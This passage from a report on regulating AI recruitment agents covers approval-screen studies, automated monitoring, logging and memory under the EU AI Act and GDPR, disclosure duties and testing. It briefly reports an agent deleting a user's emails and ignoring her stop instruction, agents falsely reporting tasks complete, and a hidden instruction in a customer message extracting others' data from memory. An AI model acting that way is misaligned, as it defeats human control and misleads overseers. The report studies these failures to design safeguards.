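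Suppose 300 of those applications end in rejection. Reviewing only the rejections, at two minutes each, would still take 10 hours. A single recruiter working eight hours without breaks would have 96 seconds for each one.

| What people review | Time per day | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,800 actions, 30 seconds each | 40 hours | Whether the 12 actions on an application make sense together |
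| 300 rejections, 2 minutes each | 10 hours | The other 4,500 actions, including everything done for the 100 candidates who weren't rejected |
| 300 rejections and a random 5% of the other actions | About 11 hours 50 minutes | 4,275 actions, and most mistakes that happen only once |

Reviewing every action might not catch an agent using the wrong file to reject a candidate. If five recruiters share the reviews, one might see the agent open a file under the candidate's name, which looks fine, while another sees a rejection that is reasonable given that file. One recruiter with two minutes to review the whole rejection could compare the file with the application, provided the screen shows both.

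Reviewing only rejections misses mistakes in a candidate's favour. If the agent moves someone up the ranking because of another person's excellent file, nobody reviews the invitation. The applicant who loses the interview as a result gets a rejection that may look sound by itself. Reviewing decisions one at a time also can't show whether the agent rejects older applicants more often, because the employer has to compare rejection rates across many decisions to see this.

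A random sample helps reviewers find repeated mistakes. If 1% of the 4,500 other actions are wrong, there are 45 errors, and a 5% sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one. An error that occurs only once has a 5% chance of being in the sample. In both cases the reviewer still has to notice the error.

### How people decide when an agent asks

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well reviewers notice agent actions that break a user's instructions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from raw invoice data. The auditor was a permitted recipient and the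 file name looked ordinary, so the request alone gave no sign of a problem.

The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four designs of the approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
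| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving reviewers more information helped a good deal but more than doubled the time they took. It is less certain that arranging the information around the action's consequence helped. After statistical adjustment, the screen arranged this way led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log did, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen.

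As a rough illustration, suppose 9 of the employer's 300 daily rejections are wrong. At these rates, reviewers with the short description would let about five of them through and hold back 24 correct rejections. With the consequence screen, they would let about two through and hold back 41. Real recruiters would probably miss more, because half of the actions in the study were unsafe, whereas only 3% of these rejections are wrong, and people who see errors that rarely soon stop expecting them.

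One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model passed to them. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

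The people who decided on every action themselves blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 54% in the group with the AI model and 40% in the group with standing rules. The standing-rules group set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. All three groups reported similarly high control. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, which weakens the comparison, and the difference between that group and the AI model's group may be due to chance. Still, the group that decided on every action spent only about eight seconds on each and missed about two in five of the excessive ones, even in a short exercise with nothing else to do.

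Professional users describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to flatter themselves in surveys. The paper also cites a figure that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

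*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of human review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

A better system may also make recruiters less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they worked with high-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". At Jobindex, the job site examined in the paper, recruiters assess the system's suggestions but also analyse the job advertisement and search for candidates themselves, so they may find someone the system missed. A recruiter who only approves an agent's rejections is unlikely to do so.

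The override rates that IMDA suggests monitoring can't measure good oversight by themselves, because people who override often may be wrong. The employer also needs to know whether its reviewers override the right decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that human review is "not a cost-free oracle" and cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions made worse hires on average.

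AESIA suggests a way to test whether human reviewers catch an AI system's errors. The vendor adds a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the employer counts how many its reviewers catch. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a deliberate mistake in live use could harm someone. Reviewers may be more alert during a test than during routine work, so a good score shows only that they can spot the errors. A bad score is more informative, since those reviewers are unlikely to do better when they are tired.

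### Tencent's CodeBuddy

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can limit the number of approval requests while still requiring approval for some actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent Cloud that Tencent's own engineers use, plans, writes, tests and deploys software. By default, it can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the operating system, is permanent for the project or command. Network requests also need approval. For outside tools, the user sets rules to allow, ask or deny, and when someone first connects a new tool server, CodeBuddy checks whether the server is trusted.

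Users and organisations can adjust these defaults for each project. A team might relax them for an internal documentation site and tighten them for a project with access to customer data. When the agent proposes a complicated command, CodeBuddy explains it in plain language. In Tencent's example, the user learns that the command will back up a database, where the copy will go, and that the original won't change. CodeBuddy can also request approval again if a new command looks riskier than the ones of the same type that the user has already approved.

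These measures address several of the problems described in the studies, since the engineer sees a command's effect and gets fewer trivial requests. The permanent approvals are the weakest part, because the same command may have a different effect later, and the automatic check has to recognise this. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that tools shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. The explanations could also mislead if the model that wrote a faulty command also explains it, since it might repeat its own misunderstanding. Hossain and colleagues avoided this in their consequence screen by taking the facts from a separate recorder that doesn't use the agent's account of its actions. Tencent's case study describes a plausible design but gives no figures on mistakes prevented, so it doesn't show how well the design works.

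The recruitment vendor couldn't simply copy CodeBuddy's defaults, because the recruitment agent's mistake began when it opened the wrong person's record. For a coding agent, reading a file is usually the least dangerous action.

### Watching an agent at work

Someone watching an agent can step in without waiting for it to ask. Of the practitioners in Salerno's survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a task, and 52% said they check the result afterwards. Developers can do this because they usually have one task on the screen and know what it should look like. Even so, one interviewee said it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents were really doing.

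The recruitment agent's 4,800 actions over eight hours average one every six seconds, which is too fast for a person to follow all day. IMDA therefore recommends automated monitoring alongside human oversight, with alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failures to call a tool. Software can also check for unusual execution paths, and one agent can monitor another. If a human approver can't be reached, or no approval policy covers the action, the system should refuse it by default.

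The employer could have caught the original mistake with an alert that warns a recruiter whenever the agent opens a file whose email address differs from the one on the application. But somebody has to think of this beforehand, and the alert would also go off for honest candidates who have changed their email address. If it goes off 50 times a day, recruiters will learn to dismiss it, just as people dismiss approval requests.

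Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind their consequence screen, which tracks what a file contains and where its contents came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations. The 13 it missed would also have looked safe to any reviewer who relied on its summary. When the researchers let the software block actions automatically, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. This is promising for rules that software can check, such as "summary totals only", but it is less clear how such a monitor would recognise an unfair rejection.

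### Stopping halfway through a task

Yan's paper opens with a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop instruction that depends on the model's cooperation can fail, like any other instruction to a model, because the model may not follow it. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through the surrounding system where possible. A stop function should work the same way, for example by refusing all further tool calls from the agent, whatever the model produces.

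Even a stop that works immediately can leave a task half finished. To book an interview, the recruitment agent reserves a slot in the manager's calendar, marks the candidate as invited and sends the invitation. If a supervisor stops it after the second action, the employer's records will list an interview that the candidate hasn't been told about. It would be safer to let the agent finish the booking before it stops. But if the agent is about to send a rejection based on the wrong file, it should stop at once.

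Delegated work adds to the difficulty. Suppose the recruitment agent has already passed 40 names to a scheduling agent. Stopping the recruitment agent doesn't stop the scheduling agent, which has its own instructions and permissions and may keep inviting people from a faulty list. The employer can design its stop function to halt both, but the employer can't halt a candidate's personal agent or another company's booking platform. In those cases, it can only cancel the appointments and explain.

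In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the stop requirement in Article 14 treats halting an agent as straightforward, although agents that place orders or execute transactions may do things that nobody can undo and may have no clear safe state to return to. They also think the article frames oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when real control of agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

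The Act's wording supports a fairly strong reply. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a more autonomous agent needs more than a stop button. Article 14 allows a "similar procedure", which could be an orderly shutdown that completes some steps, cancels others and informs the agents downstream. It requires the system to halt in a safe state but doesn't require this to be the state in which the task began. The criticism about human attention is only partly fair, because the article provides for measures built into the system and another part of the Act requires automatic logs. However, nothing in Article 14 explicitly requires automated anomaly detection.

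The reply shows that a vendor could comply, but not how. For the recruitment agent, the vendor could define a safe state as one in which no candidate has a half-finished booking and no unsent message will go out. It could also hold all rejections until five o'clock, so that a supervisor who finds a fault at three can cancel the whole day's batch. Candidates would wait a few hours longer, but the most harmful action would stay reversible until five. Holding actions back wouldn't work for an agent that trades shares or makes instant payments, because delay defeats the purpose. If such an agent is high-risk and its vendor can't describe any safe state, the vendor may have to reduce the agent's autonomy or keep it off the market. Legislators might consider that reasonable, but critics would want them to say so explicitly.

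AESIA's guide calls for a continuity plan and a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately. An employer's managers will hesitate to switch off the agent if they no longer have enough recruiters to read the 400 applications that will arrive the next day.

Vendors hope for more detail from prEN 18229-1, the European standard on human oversight. Like the cybersecurity standard, it was still a working draft at the start of 2026. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 must address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps alone. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards committee to cover agents explicitly. Until it does, vendors have to define a safe state for each task themselves and include it in the instructions for use.

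## Records of actions and notice to people affected

When a supervisor stops the recruitment agent at three o'clock, the employer still has to find out what the agent did before then. Suppose its log has one line per email, such as "10:14, rejection sent to candidate 311". The line shows that the agent sent the email, but not why. The candidate may have been weak, the agent may have searched for the wrong person, or the search tool may have returned the wrong file.

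A fuller record would let an investigator tell these apart. For the wrongful rejection in the earlier example, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for candidate 311 |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A recruiter asks for a shortlist of eight for the accounts post |
| Identity | Recruitment agent, version 12, acting for that recruiter |
| Data read | Application 311 and old file 88 |
| Tool call and arguments (the details sent with it) | Search of past applications for the email address on application 311 |
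| Result | File 88, which has a different email address |
| Permission decision | Allowed, because the agent may read past applications |
| Human approval | None, because automatic rejections are on |

The arguments and the result are most useful together, because they show that the agent searched for the right address and that the database supplier's tool returned somebody else's file. If the log held only the tool's name, the supplier could blame the agent for a bad search and the employer couldn't disprove it. The last two entries concern the employer, which had let the agent read old files and had nobody checking rejections.

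Each entry also needs a time and a task number. If the agent hands work to a scheduling agent, it has to pass on the number too, or investigators will struggle to match the two agents' records.

The employer may also want to keep the model's written reasoning, but this is weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its choice. Running the task again may not reproduce the decision, because, as the AEPD notes, a small variation such as a delay in a tool's response can lead an agent to take a different path. To repeat a decision, the employer needs the original inputs, the data that passed between steps and the settings that control the model's randomness. The AEPD also recommends protecting the record's integrity, so the agent should not have permission to edit its own log.

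### What the AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. The article lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It prescribes none of the entries in the table for a recruitment agent.

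A vendor would have a weak case for logging only one line per email, because nobody could use such a log to discover that a search tool keeps returning the wrong files. Article 12 is less clear about how much content the log needs, such as whether it should contain the text of each file the tool returns or only the file's number.

Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the employer to keep those under its own control. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article covers a calendar company's separate log of the invitations it received, so the employer would need a contract to be sure of getting that log.

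Keeping records for six months may not be enough. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an authority that investigates after a year could read how the vendor designed the agent but might find no record of what the agent did. An employer that compares rejection rates between age groups once a year also needs a longer period, though it could keep totals and delete the individual entries.

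Singapore and NIST set no minimum period for keeping logs. IMDA advises organisations to decide first what they want their logs for, and to prioritise risky activities such as payments and database changes. This is sensible for most agents, but the recruitment agent went wrong when it read a file, and an employer following this advice might not have logged that step in detail.

NIST's main framework calls for organisations to monitor AI systems in use but doesn't specify what a log should contain. Under its security catalogue, SP 800-53, audit records should show what happened, when and where, the source and outcome of the event, and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. The organisation chooses how long to keep them. These controls predate today's agents and don't mention recording the user's instruction or a human approval. In its draft paper on agent identity, NIST asks how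 to make agents' logs tamper-proof and link each action to the person who authorised it, but doesn't offer an answer.

More detail should come from ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, and lists it as a final draft. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that it had just reached this stage, at which national standards bodies vote on a practically finished text. prEN 18229-1, the European draft that covers logging and human oversight, had reached public enquiry by then.

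iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. Vendors would then have less than six months before the duties for recruitment systems begin, and the Official Journal would still have to cite the standard.

### Whether full logs conflict with data protection law

The record of the wrongful rejection contains personal data about the candidate, the owner of file 88 and the recruiter. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for specified purposes, and may keep it only as long as those purposes require. But an investigator would rather keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which entry will matter.

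The AEPD treats logs as both a safeguard and a risk. They deter abuse and let an organisation audit an agent, but detailed records about staff can become what the AEPD calls "hyper-surveillance". IMDA, for example, suggests monitoring reviewers' override rates and response times. An employer might collect this data to check its human oversight and later use it for a different purpose, such as a pay review.

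The AEPD also warns about components that several activities share. If the employer uses one language model for recruitment, sick leave and expenses, the model's log receives text from all of them. Anyone who can read that log could build a profile of an employee that no single department holds. The risk is greater if another company runs the model.

As written, the AI Act and the GDPR don't contradict each other. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and Article 12 requires logging only relevant events, not everything the agent read. The GDPR lets an organisation process data when a legal obligation requires it, and exempts such data from the right to erasure. A candidate therefore can't make the employer delete an entry that Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires it to keep.

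The employer can't use that argument until December 2027, when Article 26(6) starts to apply to recruitment systems. Before then, it needs another reason to refuse, such as defending itself against a legal claim, and has to show that it needs the entries for that purpose.

An employer can satisfy both laws by separating its records. The AEPD recommends that a shared component record only the origin and type of each request, while the content goes into a separate log for each activity. It also recommends strict deletion dates for different categories of data. For the recruitment agent, the result might look like this (the periods are only illustrations):

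| Record | Contents | Who can read it | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company's log | Origin and type of each request | The model company's engineers | After 30 days |
| Action log | Times, tool calls, file numbers, permission decisions and approvals | The employer's auditors | After 12 months |
| Content log | Search results and the agent's emails | Two investigators, after a complaint or an alert | After 6 months |
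| Agent's memory | Notes on the candidate | The agent, for this vacancy only | When the vacancy closes |

The 30-day retention period is possible only because the model company controls its own log and is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent. If the vendor ran the model itself, the six-month minimum would probably cover that log too. Because the minimum applies to whatever the system logs automatically, a vendor has to limit the log's content when designing it and can't make up for recording everything by deleting early.

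File numbers save space and protect privacy, but if the employer deletes file 88 after three months, the number in the action log refers to a file that no longer exists. The employer has to keep the file as long as the action log, or copy the lines the agent relied on into the content log.

Even with separate logs, the content log will include sensitive details from applications, such as a disability. Software could delete these automatically, but that might also remove evidence that the agent counted the disability against the candidate. For a hiring agent, it seems better to keep such details for a limited time under strict access rules, since the candidates are the people most likely to need them.

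Candidates can also use these records, because the GDPR lets them request a copy of their data. The AEPD says organisations must design an agent's logs and memory so that people can exercise this right. The employer would have to give candidate 311 the relevant entries without revealing whose file the agent had opened. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people may learn when and why staff consulted their data, but usually not which employees consulted it. The same reasoning should let a candidate learn when and why an agent opened a file.

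### What an agent remembers

People read a log to find out what an agent did. The agent uses its memory to decide what to do next, so a mistake in memory can affect every later candidate.

The AEPD divides an agent's memory into information for the whole organisation, one activity, one case and one user. An organisation can keep these parts separate or put everything in one store and let the agent choose what to use. In the AEPD's example, a customer service agent stores past complaints in an undivided memory, and a customer who hides instructions in a message may be able to extract other people's details. The recruitment agent could cause harm without an attacker, by carrying a remark about a candidate's illness from one vacancy to the next.

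CNIL (2026), the French data protection authority, examined agents from the user's perspective in a note published with France's AI and digital council on 20 July. Agents need detailed and constantly updated knowledge of their users, which they build up through persistent memory. The CNIL thinks agents strain the GDPR's basic principles but considers those principles just as essential as before. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the note warns that users may lose control of their data because the agent keeps learning about them while the data spreads among several agents. Digital Policy Alert's (2026) summary also mentions agents' access to external data sources.

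The note suggests legal and technical measures, but Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as exploratory and says the note announces no further guidance. A company can use it to find weak points in a product, but not to predict what the CNIL will enforce. The AEPD's document is more useful for someone building an agent's memory.

How an agent stores information affects how easily an employer can meet an erasure request. If a candidate asks the employer to erase the agent's memory of them, the employer can easily delete a note filed under their name. But agents also compress old notes into summaries, and some revise their own instructions after earlier tasks, which the AEPD calls procedural memory. Suppose one candidate with a long commute missed two interviews, and the agent then adopted a rule ranking distant applicants lower. The rule doesn't identify anyone, so the right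 to erasure probably doesn't cover it, although the employer has other good reasons to delete it. The right does cover a summary that still describes a recognisable person, but the employer may not find that summary unless the agent recorded which notes went into it.

The AEPD suggests setting expiry dates for old entries, searching for leftover passwords and providing a way to switch memory off, if necessary only for risky steps. It distinguishes this switch from telling the agent to ignore what it remembers, which leaves the data in place.

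Deleting a memory doesn't delete the log. If the content log records that the agent consulted its notes on the candidate, the text of those notes may remain there until the log's own deletion date. The employer should say so when it replies to the request.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

A candidate can ask for these records only if they suspect that an agent was involved. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has helped a little by requiring providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk, and it falls on the recruitment vendor, not the employer.

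The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this means for agents. The Commission approved the content on 20 July but left formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Its web page for the document now offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026).

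The European Commission considers that an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. A vendor could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators never adopted, but this argument would be of little use to a recruitment vendor, because candidates have to know which employer is writing anyway.

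Vendors often can't predict when their agents will interact with a person. In such cases, the Commission expects the vendor to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. One of the Commission's examples is a label at the top of an email. A line in the terms and conditions, invisible metadata, the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI isn't enough.

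One clear notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Providers may need to add reminders in riskier situations, including those where people must stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to situations that leave an average member of the audience with almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. An internal assistant for trained staff can qualify, so the vendor may not need a permanent banner for the employer's recruiters. But the Commission also wants agents to identify themselves at key steps, such as authorisation, to the people who instruct them, and it doesn't explain how this fits with the exception. The vendor can't rely on the exception for job applicants, because they are members of the public and some will have disabilities or little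 experience of AI.

### Emails to third parties and messages between agents

The person who receives an agent's email often never chose to use the agent. The guidelines cover this person as well as the user:

| Situation | Who should learn of the agent under Article 50(1) |
|---|---|
| The agent emails an interview invitation | The candidate |
| The agent asks a former employer for a reference | The person who reads the request |
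| A recruiter properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it | Nobody |
| Two agents exchange messages that no person will see | Nobody |
| A candidate's personal agent reports a time it agreed with the employer's agent | The candidate, from their own agent |

A recruiter's review removes the duty to disclose only if the review is genuine. The European Commission says the mere possibility of human review must not be used to avoid disclosure. If the recruiter only clicks "approve", the vendor's label should stay on the email.

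The duty is less clear for a rejection sent from a no-reply address. The guidelines require a two-way exchange, and a vendor could argue that such an email is just an announcement. But the guidelines also count a single prompt followed by a single reply as an exchange. The candidate sent an application and the agent answered it, so the safer reading is that the duty applies.

Messages that only pass between machines are outside Article 50(1) if their outputs aren't meant to reach people. But when an employer's agent writes to a candidate, it may be unclear whether a person or a personal agent reads the mailbox. Labelling every message takes almost no effort and avoids the question. The company that provides a job-seeker's personal agent must make it identify itself when it writes to a hiring manager. The agent should also tell the job-seeker when it relies on another AI system's output.

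A label can be false, but the Commission mentions EU Digital Identity Wallets as a way for agents to identify themselves verifiably. These wallets can store electronic proof of an agent's identity and authorisations.

Article 50(2) adds a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, so that software can detect them. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief that predates the guidelines, argued that many agents fall under this duty because the models inside them generate text. The European Commission accepts that agents can be covered but applies the duty according to who receives the output. Under its approach, an email that people read needs a mark, but web requests, the model's intermediate reasoning and messages that only machines process do not. The visible label and the hidden mark fulfil different duties, so a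 vendor can't replace one with the other.

Neither of them tells the candidate that an agent ranked the applications. The GDPR already requires the employer to disclose solely automated decisions, with meaningful information about the logic involved. The AEPD adds that people must be told about new recipients of their data, such as an outside model company, and about storage periods. From December 2027, Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act will also require the employer to inform people when a high-risk recruitment system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The employer could then combine both notices in one message.

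The owner of file 88 gets no notice under Article 50, because the agent read that person's file but never contacted them.

### Notice under other frameworks

Singapore's framework recommends that organisations tell users what an agent can do, which of their data it can access and whom to contact if it malfunctions. This notice is more informative than an EU label, but it is voluntary and written mainly for people who use the agent. NIST's framework treats transparency as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and leaves the form of any notice to the organisation.

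UK law imposes no general duty to say that a message comes from an AI agent. Data protection law requires employers to explain how they use applicants' data, and consumer law may stop a business from passing an agent off as a person if this misleads customers. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses to tell users in advance when a service uses generative or high-impact AI.

American law varies by place and subject. California's 2019 bot law prohibits hiding a bot's artificial identity to trick someone into buying something or to influence their vote, so it wouldn't cover a rejection email. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates at least ten business days before they use certain automated hiring tools. If the law covers the recruitment agent's ranking, a candidate in New York should learn of the ranking before the agent opens the application, while a candidate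 in Paris may for now learn only that an agent wrote the email.

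## Testing, later changes and incident reports

Candidates can learn from a notice that an agent ranked their applications, but not whether anyone checked that it ranks them properly. The vendor tests the agent before selling it and may then change it every few weeks. Governments differ on what the vendor must test, which changes require a new assessment, and whom to tell when something goes wrong.

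### What to test besides the answers

Testers can check a chatbot by judging its replies to questions, but an agent can write a sensible reply after doing the wrong thing. In the wrongful rejection described earlier, the recruitment agent searched for the right email address, and its rejection was reasonable given the file it received, so it would have passed a test of either step alone. A tester would have found the fault only by making the search tool return someone else's file and watching what the agent did next.

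The vendor therefore has to check the agent's tool calls, run whole tasks from the recruiter's instruction to the last email, and cause failures on purpose. The search tool might time out, return two people or refuse access, and the agent should then stop or ask a recruiter instead of guessing. Testers also need to check the employer's records, not just the agent's report. Nannini and colleagues cite research on agents that reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed that it was not.

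One successful run proves little, because the agent can handle the same task differently next time. If the vendor runs 300 applications through the agent and it never uses the wrong file, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an employer with 400 applications a day could see about four such errors a day.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) presents software that generates test situations from a description of the agent's permissions, subject area, safety rules, applicable regulations and level of autonomy. For each regulation, the software writes at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule has a numerical threshold, the software adds cases just above and below it. The software also writes attacks on each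 permitted action.

In a trial across four industries, these scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on invented users. Their advantage over simply asking a language model for test cases may be due to chance. Coverage also doesn't measure how agents behave after passing the tests.

The paper's example from a Vietnamese bank is more persuasive. An agent that screened new customers for money laundering ran in shadow mode, processing cases without controlling the real outcome. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The recruitment agent depends on the same kind of name matching, and judging the tone or logic of its emails would not reveal this kind of fault.

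### Assessment before sale and gradual release

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set measures and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them before release. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the high-risk requirements.

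A recruitment vendor does this assessment itself. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The Act requires assessment by an outside body mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need one. It doesn't list tests for tool calls or failed searches, so the vendor has to work these out from the general requirements on accuracy and robustness.

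Singapore's framework gives more direct advice on agents. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, it advises organisations to test agents at different levels and on varied datasets, release them gradually, and then monitor them in real time. In the framework's example, GovTech, the statutory board that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding assistants in phases.

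In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the tool, only on low-risk systems and without external tools. This limited the damage a mistake could do. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and monitoring, worked out how to connect approved external tools safely, and tested its safeguards against attacks. It also fixed technical problems and reduced the mental effort of approvals.

The case shows a sensible order of work, but Rajah & Tann gives no figures on errors or attacks, so we can't tell how much the phases helped. The first users were also unusual, because GovTech's staff build software for a living. A clerk in another ministry might miss mistakes that they would notice.

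An employer could introduce the recruitment agent in much the same way. The agent might first rank applications for vacancies that recruiters have already filled, then draft emails for new ones, then send confirmations by itself. The employer would allow automatic rejections last, if at all. Each phase would provide evidence that a laboratory test can't provide, such as how the agent copes with the employer's badly kept old files.

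In the EU, a vendor would still need to complete the conformity assessment before a gradual release, because its duties apply in full from the first sale. Article 60 allows earlier trials on real people for systems on the high-risk list. The vendor needs an authority's approval, the participants' informed consent and a way to reverse the system's decisions, and a trial normally lasts no more than six months. Free consent could be hard to get from job applicants, since few will want to refuse a request from the company they hope to join.

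NIST's framework also covers testing, later changes and incidents, under its Measure and Manage functions. Under Measure, an organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to actual use, evaluates whether the system can fail safely, and involves assessors who were not its front-line developers. Under Manage, the organisation decides whether to go ahead, then monitors the system and plans for changes and incidents. The recommendation to involve separate assessors is stricter than the AI Act's requirements for a recruitment vendor, but it is not binding.

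### When a change calls for a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the same employer continues to use the system.

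When a change requires a new assessment, companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr (2026) cites in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. Schnurr wrote the paper for a Brussels think tank, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in light regulation, but the guide does contain this rule.

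For the recruitment agent, the test might give these results:

| Change | Probably routine | Probably a substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor planned for replacements, and the new version stays within limits it set and tested | An unplanned replacement changes how often the agent rejects different groups |
| New tool | A second calendar service with the same permissions | Web search, which lets the agent read candidates' social media |
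| Accumulated memory | Notes on one vacancy that the agent deletes when it closes | A lasting rule against distant applicants, which the agent wrote after two missed interviews |
| Changed instructions | A politer rejection email | An order to rank current staff for promotion |

The new model is the hardest of the four changes to judge. Schnurr considers a hiring system whose vendor replaces the underlying model and significantly changes its accuracy, and concludes that the answer depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. A vendor might write in that assessment that it will replace the model from time to time, which would literally count as foreseeing the change. But an authority could reasonably reply that the vendor foresaw a replacement without assessing its effects, such as whether the new version treats older applicants fairly.

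Article 43(4) supports the authority's view by analogy. It exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, but only if the provider planned them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The vendor's safest course is to describe the replacement procedure in the first assessment, including the tests each new model must pass and the limits on its error rates. The vendor's contract with the model company should also specify the model version and require the company to keep to it, since the company could otherwise update the model without the vendor noticing.

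Adding web search exposes an agent to uncontrolled input and new personal data, which affects both security and fairness, even though the agent's purpose stays the same. Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes adding external tools and revising instructions in a way that unlocks new capabilities.

An agent's memory can change without anyone deciding to change it. Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system" and doesn't require a person to have made it, so a rule the agent wrote for itself can qualify. If the employer switched on a memory feature that the vendor had assessed with clear limits, that assessment would cover ordinary notes.

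When instructions change, it matters who changed them and how. Schnurr describes a human resources department that uses the vendor's settings page to adjust scoring weights and lower the cut-off for a shortlist. The code stays the same, but different people get interviews. Since the vendor offered those settings, it should have assessed the range they allow. An employer that goes beyond that range may have made a substantial modification and become the provider. Telling the agent to rank staff for promotion is a clearer case, because it adds a different listed use.

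Systems already on sale before December 2027 are exempt until they undergo a "significant" design change. The Act's recitals treat such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the same analysis applies to both.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

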